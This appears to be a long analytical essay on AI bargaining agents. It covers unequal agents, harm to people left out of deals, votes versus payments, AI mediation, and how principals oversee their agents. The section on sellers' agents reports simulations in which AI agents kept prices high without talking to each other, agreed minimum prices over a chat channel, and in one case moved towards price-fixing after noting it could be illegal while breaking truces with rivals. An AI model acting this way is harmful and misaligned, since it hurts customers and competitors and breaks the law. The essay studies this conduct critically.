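A buyer using the smaller model lost less than 3 percentage points against a GPT-5.2 seller, while a seller using it lost more than 14 against a GPT-5.2 buyer. Weak agents also lost more as sellers in the earlier study, but the difference was not clear in *Project Deal*. If the pattern is real, it matters to residents with a right to clean air, because they are selling their consent.

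But more capable agents do not always bargain better. Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the flagship models of OpenAI and Google. It tended to respond passively to the other side's offers, while Google's model typically claimed more than four-fifths of the gain in its first offer.

A principal's circumstances can matter more than the quality of the agent. In the table, the buyer's share is about 17 points higher against a weaker agent than against a stronger one. In the Nash example, where the deal adds 40, 17% of the gain is worth about 7, while the firm's better outside option left the individual with 20 less. This comparison is rough, but the supply experiment is consistent with it. In its negotiations between the two OpenAI models, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% when the seller was the patient party to about 67% when the buyer was.

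None of these experiments fully tests Kulveit's scenario, in which one side's agent also thinks for longer. Liang and Xu varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before each move. More reasoning led to quicker deals but did not significantly change how the parties split the gain. However, Liang and Xu seem to have given both sides the same amount of reasoning, so their experiment could not show whether one side benefits from reasoning more than the other.

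### Does the gap close as models improve?

Stronger models agree to far fewer money-losing contracts. In the supply experiment, the weakest group of models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group never. Cheap agents may therefore soon be good enough to protect their principals from such contracts.

The share each side gets, however, depends on how the two agents compare, which need not change if both improve. No study here measures the gap in the same way across several generations of models. The results for DeepSeek-R1, Opus and GPT-5.2 cannot show a trend because they come from different markets, and some are percentages of a price while others are percentages of a gain.

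The gap might still narrow if extra negotiating skill stops helping beyond some point. In noughts and crosses, extra skill is useless once both players know how to force a draw, and haggling over a broken bike may be similar. A ten-year contract with hundreds of clauses probably leaves more room for a cleverer agent to win.

The best evidence for cheap agents comes from *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026). The researchers, who work for the software company Intercom, trained small models to sell by rewarding them for better terms. They then tested these models and two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, on the same 1,152 sales negotiations. The highest possible score was 1, and a failed negotiation scored −0.3.

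| Seller | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained model, 2.3 billion parameters | 0.460 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.504 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.515 |
| Trained model, 4.5 billion parameters | 0.518 |
| Untrained model, 12 billion parameters | 0.525 |
| Trained model, 12 billion parameters | 0.601 |
| Trained model, 31 billion parameters | 0.623 |

A model with fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up, is cheaper to run. The trained model with 4.5 billion parameters fits on a single graphics card, yet its score was not detectably different from those of the two commercial models. So a cheap agent can match an expensive one that hasn't been trained to negotiate. But a firm can train its agents too, and larger models still scored higher with the same training. The last increase in size, from 12 to 31 billion parameters, added only about 0.02 to the score. That might be a sign of a ceiling, but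 the evidence is weak because the researchers trained each model only once with these settings.

The successful tactics are also fairly simple. In 15,000 negotiations among five leading models, Bergemann and colleagues found that agents that opened firmly and conceded slowly tended to get the largest share and also closed the most deals. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably benefit from knowing it, and that opening offers largely determined the result. Any agent can learn to open firmly, so this advantage should not last long. When both sides do it, the advantage may cancel out, or more negotiations may fail.

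### Many agents with one principal

Part of Kulveit's argument would hold even if a law gave individuals and corporations equally good agents. A corporation could still run more of them, and they would share information and follow a single strategy because they serve one principal. The agents of a thousand individuals would have different goals and would have to agree with each other before they could act together.

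Kulveit also suspects that AI suits corporations better than it suits people. A corporation has to spread its thinking over many brains, and it loses information and time when they pass messages to each other. It can avoid much of this loss by moving that work to AI. An individual has less to gain, because a human brain is already good at running one person.

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (*Agentic Inequality*, 2025) also treat the number of agents as an advantage separate from their quality. In their view, running many agents in parallel is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool. Several mediocre agents can sometimes outperform one excellent agent, but the benefit of adding more can fall sharply if they are alike.

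Using many agents at once can also improve a principal's outside option. A firm whose agents interview a thousand applicants at once will probably find someone almost as good as its first choice, and its outside option in the Nash example might then rise from 10 to 50. An applicant's agent can also approach a thousand firms, but only if there are that many. In a town with one factory, the factory gains far more from easier searching than an applicant does.

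Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens. He still wants individuals to have representatives, which he thinks help at the margin, because otherwise only corporations and states would have them.

### What would make the bargaining more equal?

Krier expects agents to become cheap commodities. He points out that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's, and he thinks work that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies. But agents differ from phones because a billionaire can buy hers a hundred times as much computing power. How much this helps her depends on whether there is a limit to how well an agent can do in the negotiation. Cheap agents also do little to improve an individual's outside options, meaning what she can fall back on if there is no deal, unless they find her an alternative she would otherwise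 have missed.

For people who cannot afford even a cheap agent, Krier suggests public support, like public defenders or Sweden's school vouchers. The state could issue "agent vouchers" or computing credits that are generous for healthcare choices and democratic decisions but do not cover disputes over garage parking. It could also give everyone the same basic allocation to spend as they like, so that officials would not have to decide which negotiations are essential.

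Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea, which they call universal basic agency. On this view, justice entitles every citizen to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others have better agents or more of them. They leave open whether governments should provide a public agent or subsidise private ones. A single public provider could lock people in and weaken competition, which might make the inequality worse.

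A voucher puts a floor under the quality of an individual's agent, but it does not limit what the other side spends or change what she falls back on. In the Nash example, she gets 30 even though her agent is as good as the firm's. Money might help her more. An unemployment benefit that raised her outside option from 10 to 30 would raise her share to 40. An income that she received with or without a deal would not affect what the deal adds, but it would make her less desperate, as the savings of 100 did. (Krier's proposal to decide some community questions by equal votes would take wealth out of those decisions altogether.)

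Another possibility is to keep unequal agents apart. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar capability. This could work in a market where a buyer can choose among many sellers, but residents cannot choose which factory is next to them. The paper also leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing inequalities. It predicts that agents will reduce one of these, the power of online platforms over their users.

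Pooling could reduce all three advantages. If 10,000 residents bargain together, as Krier proposes, they can share the cost of an excellent agent and follow one strategy. Pooling also weakens the firm's outside option if that option is to deal with other members of the group, but not if it lies outside the group. Suppose ten workers each get 30 because the firm can play them off against one another. If they bargain as one and the firm has nobody else to turn to, its outside option falls back to 10 per worker, and each worker gets 50. If the firm could instead move to another town and still make 50 per worker, each of them would get 30 even when bargaining together.

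The firm also has a reason to break up the group. It could offer one worker 60 to sign separately, then use her to keep the business running while it bargains with the rest. If this restores the firm's outside option of 50 for each of the other nine, it pays them 30 each, and its total payment falls from 500 to 330. The workers therefore need a binding agreement among themselves before they start bargaining, whereas the firm's agents already answer to one principal.

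## What happens to people whom no negotiation includes?

Workers who bargain as one with their employer may get a good deal, but that deal can harm other people. Suppose the agents of two firms negotiate a contract that leaves each firm better off by 10 and each of 50 outsiders worse off by 1. The firms gain 20 and the outsiders lose 50, so the total falls by 30. Bargaining took little effort, both firms signed willingly and on equal terms, a court will enforce the contract, and both agents served their principals faithfully, but the 50 outsiders had no part in the negotiation.

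People can be missing from a negotiation for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Who is missing | Example | What would bring them in |
|---|---|---|
| People without an agent | The households in the next courtyard, at the far end of the noisy ducts | An agent they can afford |
| People who do not know that a deal affects them | Shoppers who pay more because sellers' agents avoid undercutting each other | Someone who traces the harm and tells them |
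| People without legal standing | Villagers across the border from a factory | A law or treaty that gives them a claim |
| Future people and animals | Whoever drinks the local groundwater in sixty years | A representative whom somebody else appoints |

None of these people are free riders, who could join an agreement but prefer not to. Many people will lack an agent for some time. Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK only in November 2026, and the country's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), expected similar products to follow within months.

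Legal standing is the right to bring a matter before a court. If the villagers don't have it, the factory's agent can ignore every message from their agents, however capable those agents are.

### Why insiders make harmful deals

Segal (1999) explains in *Contracting with Externalities* that harm to people outside a deal can be a source of profit. In his model, one party makes public offers to several others, each of whom may care which offers the rest accept. To get someone to sign, that party has to leave them at least as well off as if they alone refused. It therefore keeps the total gain minus the sum of what each of the others would get by refusing alone. If the deals do not affect people who refuse, it does best by making the total gain as large as possible. But if the deals harm those people, it tends to make too many deals, because each new one makes refusing less attractive.

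One of Segal's applications is exclusive dealing, in which customers promise not to buy from a rival. Suppose an established seller earns 6 from each of three customers. Each customer would be 8 better off if a cheaper rival opened, but the rival needs at least two of them to open. The seller offers each customer a tiny fee to sign. A customer who expects the other two to sign loses nothing by signing, since the rival will not open anyway. If all three reason this way, the seller keeps his 18 and the customers miss out on 24.

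The customers' bargaining agents could prevent this by agreeing with each other to refuse. But the seller can then offer two of the customers slightly more than 8 each, which makes signing worthwhile for them whatever anyone else does. He spends about 16 to protect 18. The third customer gets no offer and loses 8. If her agent had heard about the offers in time, it could have paid one of the other two to refuse. The seller would have had only 2 left to outbid her, so she would have kept most of her 8.

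Someone who signs one contract can also be an outsider to the next. In another of Segal's examples, with larger numbers here, a supplier sells to two shops, and the shops' resale price is 200 minus the total number of items. The supplier and the shops together earn most from 100 items at a price of 100. Suppose the first shop buys 50 items on the understanding that the second will also buy 50. The supplier and the second shop then do best by trading 75 items instead, which lowers the price to 75. Together they gain 625, and the first shop loses 1,250.

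But the shoppers gain about 2,800 from the lower price, so society as a whole is better off. A bargain that is bad for the insiders can therefore benefit the public. Segal's measure of efficiency covers only the contracting parties, and he acknowledges in a footnote that it has no normative appeal when the outcome also affects consumers.

Cheaper bargaining makes both kinds of deal more common. If lawyers charged 25 to draw up the contract in the opening example, the two firms would not sign it, and the fee would incidentally protect the outsiders. Suppose a hundred such contracts are possible, each worth 20 to its parties, and agents reduce the cost of drawing up each one to nothing. If 20 of them also cost outsiders 50 each, the parties gain 2,000 and the outsiders lose 1,000. If more than 40 do, the outsiders lose more than the parties gain, and society would have been better off if legal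 fees had prevented all hundred contracts.

Deals can also benefit outsiders, in which case Segal's model predicts that too few will be made. Easier bargaining may not solve this either. In *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, Gomes finds that some inefficiency can remain even as bargaining frictions disappear, when an agreement among all the parties would be inefficient.

### Sellers' agents that avoid competing

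Customers have no part in any understanding between sellers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), four AI agents each set the price of one product that cost 1 to make. If each seller chose its most profitable price given the others' prices in a single round, all four would charge about 1.33. A monopolist that owned all four products would charge about 2.05. Lee's demand formula implies that moving from the lower price to the higher one would raise the sellers' combined profit by about 0.48, cost customers about 0.66, and increase the share of customers who buy nothing from under 2% to 24%.

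The agents could not communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination. Over 200 rounds, four copies of a Claude model in the same market captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Gemini agents captured 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents captured none of it, but only because their prices rose gradually above the monopoly level, which is no better for buyers.

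Lee's agents kept prices high just by watching each other, which may not be illegal, since competition law generally requires an agreement. Agents that can talk to each other sometimes do agree. In the simulated auctions of *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, sellers' agents used an optional chat channel to set minimum prices, and one proposed that they take turns making the sale. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could be illegal and later moved towards it anyway. It also broke 11 truces with its competitors, which may have harmed those competitors more than its customers.

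These are all simulations, and results differ a good deal with the details. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), studies have typically used identical or nearly identical agents in highly stylised markets. Lee addresses part of this with mixed markets, which were on average no less collusive than markets with a single model, though the market with one agent of each kind was less collusive.

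How a seller sets up its agent also affects prices, as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set one price per round could keep prices high when competing against copies of themselves. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and updated their pricing less often, moved towards the competitive price. Using the second set-up might therefore keep prices down, but sellers choose the set-up and their customers have no say in it.

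*Algorithmic Collusion or Algorithmic Confusion?*, a research review from PYMNTS, adds that high prices often come from limitations in the algorithms, and that more sophisticated algorithms often compete harder. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models might treat buyers better, though Opus 5's behaviour is a reason not to count on that.

There is also some evidence from real markets. Lee cites research on German petrol stations that found higher margins where two local competitors had both adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. Petrol prices are public, so an authority can study them. PYMNTS's *When Two AI Agents Talk* warns that agents that bargain privately, for example over the last seat on a plane, could reach similar results and leave no record to investigate.

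### Can agents find and organise the losers?

Krier replies that agents can represent the scattered people who lose from a decision. When homeowners block a new building, the people who would have paid lower rents do not know what they are losing, so the columnist Janan Ganesh calls them an "unconscious blob". In Krier's proposal, their agents would calculate this loss, and the coalition blocking the building would have to compensate them for it. Similarly, a billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer to everyone who would lose access.

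This would work well in the opening example if all 50 outsiders had agents and a right to be asked. The firms would have to pay 50 for a contract worth 20, so they would drop it. Even without that right, the outsiders could each pay the firms 0.5 to drop it. But any two firms could then draft harmful contracts just to be paid for abandoning them, and their agents could draft a thousand in a few hours.

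Somebody also has to find the people affected. Agents should be good at this when the harm can be traced, as with smoke, because they can combine emissions records with wind data and addresses. It is harder when the harm is that people pay a higher price than they otherwise would. The two firms' agents have no reason to look for people whom their principals would have to pay, and the outsiders' agents cannot assess a contract they have never seen. Even at the beach, it is unclear whom to count. The woman who swims there every morning would have to be included, and perhaps also a family that might have visited in August.

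Then somebody has to decide how large the loss is. Suppose twenty homeowners block a building in a city where 100,000 tenants each pay 10,000 a year in rent. If the building would have lowered rents by 0.1%, the tenants lose 1 million a year and each homeowner owes them 50,000. If it would have lowered rents by 0.5%, each homeowner owes 250,000. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and the tenants' agents would favour the higher estimate. More computing power might narrow the range, but nobody can observe what rents would have been with the building.

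Even if everyone agreed on the figure, it would still be unclear who has a right to the money. Landlords would have lost whatever their tenants would have saved in rent. The homeowners owe at least 1 million a year if the rule counts only tenants, but almost nothing if it also counts landlords, because the losses and gains then roughly cancel out.

Most legal systems rightly do not let people veto every deal that makes them poorer. A bakery that lowers its prices harms the bakery across the road, but few people think it should need its competitor's permission. Ignoring all such losses would also be a mistake. In the automation model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, firms lose sales when their rivals lay off workers, and those losses make everyone worse off. Agents can estimate these losses, but they cannot work out from the estimates which losses entitle people to be asked. That has to be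 settled before the bargaining starts, as does the default entitlement.

### Parties who refuse to bargain

Some people are missing from negotiations because they do not want a deal, like the person with a pathogen whom Krier leaves to the state. He would also have the state deal with what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation, such as an easy way to make nuclear weapons. But he thinks agents could help the state respond, since it would need to coordinate people very quickly.

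Paying people not to attack would be dangerous even if they were willing to negotiate. Segal shows that a party who can make each deal depend on everyone's answers will choose an efficient outcome, but will also threaten the harshest available punishment for anyone who refuses. One of his examples of a deal that affects others is the sale of a nuclear weapon. By the same logic, a seller could demand money from several countries and threaten to sell the weapon to the enemy of any country that refused. The seller might then keep the weapon, which would be efficient, but the countries would have paid to be no safer than before. A law against such sales protects them without a payment, if somebody can enforce it.

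### Who speaks for people who can instruct nobody?

The people who will drink the groundwater in sixty years cannot tell an agent what they want, and many of them have not been born yet. Animals want things, but they cannot give instructions or object to a deal an agent makes for them.

Those left out of a negotiation might be protected by participants who care about them. Suppose a farm gains 30 from keeping its hens in small cages, and each of 200 residents would pay 0.1 to stop it. Their agents can offer only 20, so the cages stay. If the residents cared twice as much, their agents could offer 40 and the cages would go, even though the hens' suffering was the same. The hens' suffering affects the outcome only as far as other people are willing and able to pay to prevent it.

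A government can appoint a representative for people whom no negotiation includes, such as future generations. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, for example, created a commissioner who advises public bodies and reviews their work but cannot veto their decisions. In a negotiation, a representative with no veto would depend on the other parties' goodwill, but a veto would let the representative block a deal or demand compensation.

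Suppose a company and a town would gain 100 by burying waste that will leak in sixty years and cause 400 of harm. A commissioner with a veto, representing the people who will be harmed, could ask for a fund to cover the damage. At a real return of 3% a year, 68 invested today grows to about 400, so the company and the town could pay for the damage and still gain 32. This is better than leaving those people unrepresented, and cheap agents could make such arrangements routine.

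The fund would have to survive sixty years of governments that might prefer to spend it. Without the fund, the commissioner would have to decide how much future harm counts today. If she discounts it by 3% a year, the 400 shrinks to 68 and she approves the project. At 1% it shrinks only to 220 and she refuses. The future residents cannot tell her which rate to use, and the company and the town gain if she picks the higher one. An ordinary principal can dismiss an agent who makes a bad decision, but only people alive today can dismiss the commissioner. An AI commissioner might forecast the leak better, but somebody would still have to set the discount rate.

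Somebody also has to decide whom the commissioner represents. The law that creates her office might include everyone who will ever live near the site or only the next two generations, and it might count hens but not fish. People alive today could negotiate about this, and those who care about their grandchildren might insist on a strong commissioner. But the result would depend on who took part and what they were willing to give up. The ten owners who fitted the noisy ducts could have bargained fairly among themselves over whether to count the people in the next courtyard, and unanimously agreed not to.

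## Do voluntary deals give people control without votes or a state?

Most societies use votes to decide whose interests count. Votes also settle many of the questions that Krier wants agents to settle by payment. The two methods can give opposite answers even if everyone takes part and every agent faithfully represents its principal.

In a hypothetical town of 100 residents beside an airport, 90 would each pay 10 to stop the night flights. The other ten make their living from the flights and would each pay 150 to keep them. If the agents compare bids, the flights continue, because the ten would pay 1,500 in total and the 90 would pay only 900, whereas a vote would stop the flights by 90 to 10.

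Keeping the flights is efficient in the economist's sense, because the ten gain 600 more than the ninety lose. But a bid depends on how much money someone has as well as on how badly she sleeps. If the ninety became richer and would each pay 20, they would outbid the ten by 1,800 to 1,500, even though the planes were no louder. Voting has a different weakness, because it counts a slightly annoyed resident as much as one who would lose her living.

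People who lose a fair vote have still taken part in a collective choice. The same can be true of people who lose an auction, if the residents agreed to settle the matter by bids and can change their minds about that later. The deals then carry out a collective choice. If nobody asked the residents, the deals only show what the highest bidders wanted.

The town can also combine the two methods. If the voters first give every resident a right to quiet, the ten can offer to pay each of the ninety 12 to allow the flights, which costs each of the ten 108. Compared with having no flights, each of the ten is then 42 better off and each of the ninety is 2 better off, so even the people who voted against the flights have a reason to accept.

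### Who chooses between money and votes?

Krier wants agents to switch between an economic mode and a democratic mode, depending on the issue. In the economic mode, willingness to pay decides matters such as delivery routes. In the democratic mode, everyone has equal weight regardless of wealth, which he considers essential for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood.

His own examples show how hard it is to draw the line. An ugly building affects the character of a neighbourhood, yet he would let the developer buy the homeowners' consent. He also describes a part of London where residents decided to close their roads to cars at certain times, and he would let taxis that pay a fee drive through anyway.

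Because the choice of mode can settle the result, people will care about it as much as the result. In the airport town, the ten would outbid the ninety and choose bidding if the choice of mode were sold to the highest bidder, while the ninety would choose voting if it were put to a vote. Krier leaves default entitlements to democratic politics, and it would be natural to leave the choice of mode there too. Bidding would then settle only the questions that voters had agreed to settle that way.

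Krier also expects agents to improve voting. They could take part continuously rather than every few years, and delegate their principals' votes on particular subjects to people the principals trust. He concedes that minorities might use such a system to block everything, and that nobody wants millions of agents managing nuclear safety.

Frequent votes can also cycle through the same options without settling on one. Suppose three equally large groups vote on whether the flight path should run north, east or south of the town. The first group prefers north, then east, then south. The second prefers east, then south, then north, and the third prefers south, then north, then east. North then beats east by two groups to one, east beats south, and south beats north. Whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner, and if agents voted every hour, the flight path could change every hour.

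### How large a majority should a decision need?

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to choose a voting rule in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they argue that the best rule for a person minimizes the sum of the harm she expects from decisions that go against her and the time and effort she expects to spend reaching decisions. The expected harm falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity because she can then veto anything that harms her. The time and effort rise as more people have to agree.

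The table illustrates this with invented figures. It splits the cost of deciding into routine work, such as meetings and paperwork, and strategic bargaining, in which people hold out for better terms or hide what they would accept.

| Share who must agree | Cost of being outvoted | Routine work | Strategic bargaining | Total | Total without routine work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 80 |
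| 40% | 48 | 20 | 1 | 69 | 49 |
| 60% | 24 | 30 | 3 | 57 | 27 |
| 80% | 10 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 90 | 140 | 90 |

Of these rules, the 60% threshold is best today. If agents did all the routine work for free, the 80% threshold would be best. Unanimity would be best only if the strategic cost also fell a lot. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would always want unanimous consent if decision costs were negligible. Krier's hope for voluntary deals in place of imposed rules is close to this conclusion.

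But *The Costs of Decision-Making* attributes much of the cost of deciding to strategy. Everyone expects to gain from an agreement, but each person hides her preferences to get a larger share. As the rule approaches unanimity, people also have more reason to hold out because nobody can replace them. Agents do not remove these motives, and private information can block unanimous agreement even when talking is free. Agents that can wait for months might even raise the strategic cost. If they doubled it in the table while removing all the routine work, the totals for 60% and 80% would both be 30.

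Buchanan and Tullock give the example of towns where the owners of 20% of the nearby property can block a change in how someone may use a piece of land. The change needs the consent of the other 80%, which is much easier to get than everyone's. They see nothing special about a simple majority and would use different rules for different decisions. A person might want near-unanimity for decisions that could take her property, but accept a lower threshold for fire safety or mosquito control.

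Their method assumes that people choose the rule before they know which side they will be on. Suppose a newcomer to the airport town is equally likely to become any of the 100 residents. If the flights stop, she has a 10% chance of losing 150, an expected loss of 15. If they continue without compensation, she has a 90% chance of losing 10, an expected loss of 9. She would therefore prefer a rule that keeps the flights. This is a good argument for letting bids decide, provided that 150 reflects how much the flights matter to the ten residents and not just how rich they are.

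It is much weaker if she knows she is one of the ninety, or if the same ten families win every auction. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their analysis has little relevance to a society with sharp, predictable divisions in which one group already has the advantage. Bargaining agents could make agreement on rules harder, because an agent with detailed information about its principal can predict which rule will favour her. Buchanan and Tullock also acknowledge that a group needs a rule for choosing its rules, then another rule for choosing that one, and so on. They set this aside by assuming that everyone agrees at the first stage.

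### Two views of the state

Krier wants the state to guarantee the framework within which agents bargain. Kulveit wants a state whose institutions are designed to preserve and increase citizens' power to act.

The two views differ most over voluntary deals that leave people with less power later. Suppose the airport offers each resident 50 to give up their vote on flights permanently. One vote in a hundred seldom changes a result, so many residents might accept, and the airport would never have to ask them again. A state that enforced every voluntary contract would enforce this one, but the kind of state Kulveit wants would refuse, just as democracies already forbid people to sell their votes. Krier could also reject the deal by treating the vote as a constitutional right, but he would then be protecting people's power from their own agreements.

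Kulveit's proposal depends on a state that empowers its citizens, but he counts states among the powerful actors that may gain at the expense of individuals. No outside court can make a state keep a promise to empower its citizens, so the citizens would have to keep it aligned, which already requires some collective control. Many people already have some control through elections and courts. His short essay explains why agents need such a state alongside them, but it offers no method for building one.

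### When voluntary agreement fails

A government can also replace an agreement that people would not join. In the courtyard, each machine does 9 of harm to its owner's neighbours. If the government charges 9 for each night a machine runs, a household that would have gained 2 by running its machine loses 7 instead, so it stops. The charge applies whether or not a household agrees to it, so none can stay out and benefit when the others stop.

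The tax also works when circumstances change. If a new machine makes running it for a night worth 12, each household gains 2 after the tax and its own share of the noise, so all ten run their machines. If the government then divides the revenue equally among the households, each ends up with 2, which is better than silence. In the automation model, a tax of 0.315 per task would reduce each of the ten firms' automation from 66.5% to 35%, the level that is best for them together.

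People can still consent to this kind of compulsion. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people might unanimously choose a rule that lets a majority overrule them later, if they expect to lose less from being outvoted than from bargaining until everyone agrees.

Krier objects that taxes are blunt. A sugar tax, for example, hits the poor harder and charges many people whose diets impose no costs on the health system. He proposes that a health insurer's agent offer a customer a lower premium if she lets her own agent discourage her from buying sugary food. This could work well between an insurer and its customer, who already have a contract. It would help less with smoke or noise, because people who refuse the deal can keep harming others.

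A tax also requires someone to estimate the harm, and the majority may abuse it. If the airport town charges each of the ten 90 and gives each of the ninety 10, the flights continue and nobody is worse off than without them. But the ninety could vote to charge each of the ten 149 and take nearly all the gain, or charge 200 and end the flights. Agents could help measure the noise, though they would have reason to exaggerate how much it bothers their principals.

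### Can AI help people decide together?

The political scientist James Fishkin has described a conflict between three democratic aims: including many people, giving them equal influence, and having them think the question through. A referendum achieves the first two, while a small citizens' assembly is better at the last two. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) examine whether AI could ease this conflict. Their main example is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that looks for common ground.

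Each member of a small group writes an opinion. A language model drafts possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the leading statements. The participants rank these, criticise the winner and receive revised versions. In experiments, people endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The first-round statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised statements gave the minority extra weight.

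This would help the ten residents who depend on the flights, because they could explain in writing what a ballot cannot show. The final choice still uses rankings, partly because people asked how strongly they feel can gain by exaggerating. People also agree more easily on a statement than on what to do. Everyone in the town might endorse a statement that flights should "respect both sleep and livelihoods" without settling whether a plane may land at 2 a.m.

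The participants also have to read, write and come back for each round. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform meant to save them this work by having agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion for her, propose group statements and rank the alternatives.

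The agents' opinions were similar to one another. On a measure of textual similarity where 1 is the maximum, opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes about a user did not make her agent's opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that a model's habits may replace some of its user's views. If that happened in the airport town, a poll of 100 agents might count the same model-generated opinion 100 times.

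Low and colleagues also used AI models to judge ten ways of producing a group statement. The platform's own method best represented the agents' opinions, but its statements were usually too general to act on. A single model told to be specific wrote the most practical statements, but they represented the opinions less well.

### Mediators between agents

Other studies test mediators in negotiations over particular deals. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), AI mediators suggested trade-offs about five times as often as human mediators. Sellers scored higher with an AI mediator than with a human one when the two sides' priorities left more room for trade-offs.

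A mediator between AI agents does not always do better than direct negotiation. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) compared agents that negotiated directly for up to eight turns with a mediator that was told to maximise the total gain and proposed a single trade, which either agent could refuse. When the mediator had little or only rough information about what the goods were worth to each side, direct negotiation did better, because the agents could learn from each other's messages. Precise values helped the mediator find good trades but made direct negotiations worse, because agents could use them against each other. This supports Forethought's idea of telling a mediator things that the other side never hears. However, the researchers supplied the values, so the agents could not lie about them.

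Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that mediation should begin earlier, when principals choose their agents. In one of their invented examples, two parties each pick a strong or a cheap model, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without mediation, both pick the cheap model, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first party gets 4.62 and the second 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party loses 0.05, so it would accept the ban only with compensation.

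Madmon and Tennenholtz also used data from bargaining between 13 older models. Restricting both sides to selected models from one company raised the total gain by about 11%, and recommending pairs of models with conditional discounts raised it by about 30%. A platform with this much influence over its users' agents acts like a small government, so the users need some say in what it tries to maximise. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can redistribute gains and harm outsiders, and suggest that the mediator's objectives account for both.

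### Where do the preferences come from?

Kulveit sketches a second objection, that almost all purely economic solutions ignore where human preferences come from. Bargaining agents start from their principals' wishes, but a stronger party may have shaped those wishes before the negotiation begins.

Suppose the ten residents who want the flights owe each of the other ninety at least 10 in compensation, or 900 in total. They could first spend 2 on each of the ninety, or 180 in total, on a campaign that makes the planes seem exciting. If the ninety then mind the noise only 4 each, the compensation falls to 360, and the ten save 360 after paying for the campaign. Every agent represents its principal faithfully, everyone signs willingly, and the result is efficient by the preferences people have after the campaign.

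Krier wants an agent to follow its principal as she changes, which makes the problem harder to detect. A customer who accepts the insurer's offer may come to dislike sugar and be glad of it. Her agent might record this change just as it would record one that a soft drink company had secretly produced. Freezing her preferences would not solve this, because people learn, and deliberation is supposed to change minds. The agent could instead keep a record of who tried to influence her and ask whether she approves. Voting has the same problem, since the same campaign could change how the ninety vote.

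### Understanding, ratifying and revoking

A principal has little control over her agent if she cannot follow what it has agreed to. But checking 500 small deals a day, at a minute each, would take her more than eight hours. Reviewing every move can also waste good proposals, as seems to have happened in Zhu and colleagues' chip game.

A principal could approve whole categories of small, easily reversed deals and ratify large or hard-to-undo ones individually. Before she ratifies a deal, she should be able to learn what she gives up, for how long, and what happens if she refuses. She may need that explanation from someone other than the agent that negotiated the deal, in case the agent has misunderstood her.

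Being able to correct an agent is not enough if people seldom do it. Low and colleagues let users edit or withdraw anything their agents had written, and emailed them an action to review each week. Of 91 users whose agents submitted opinions through the platform, only 8 revised one. Some may have been satisfied, but others probably never looked. Correcting an agent's notes also changed only its future contributions, so users had to find and fix the old ones themselves.

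Deals are harder to withdraw than opinions because other people rely on them. A resident can dismiss her agent at any time, but if she could also cancel every deal it had made, nobody would negotiate with it. The residents could instead let the airport's permission expire after five years unless they renew it together. They would then get to decide again even if none of them had been watching, though the ten would probably pay less for flights they might lose.
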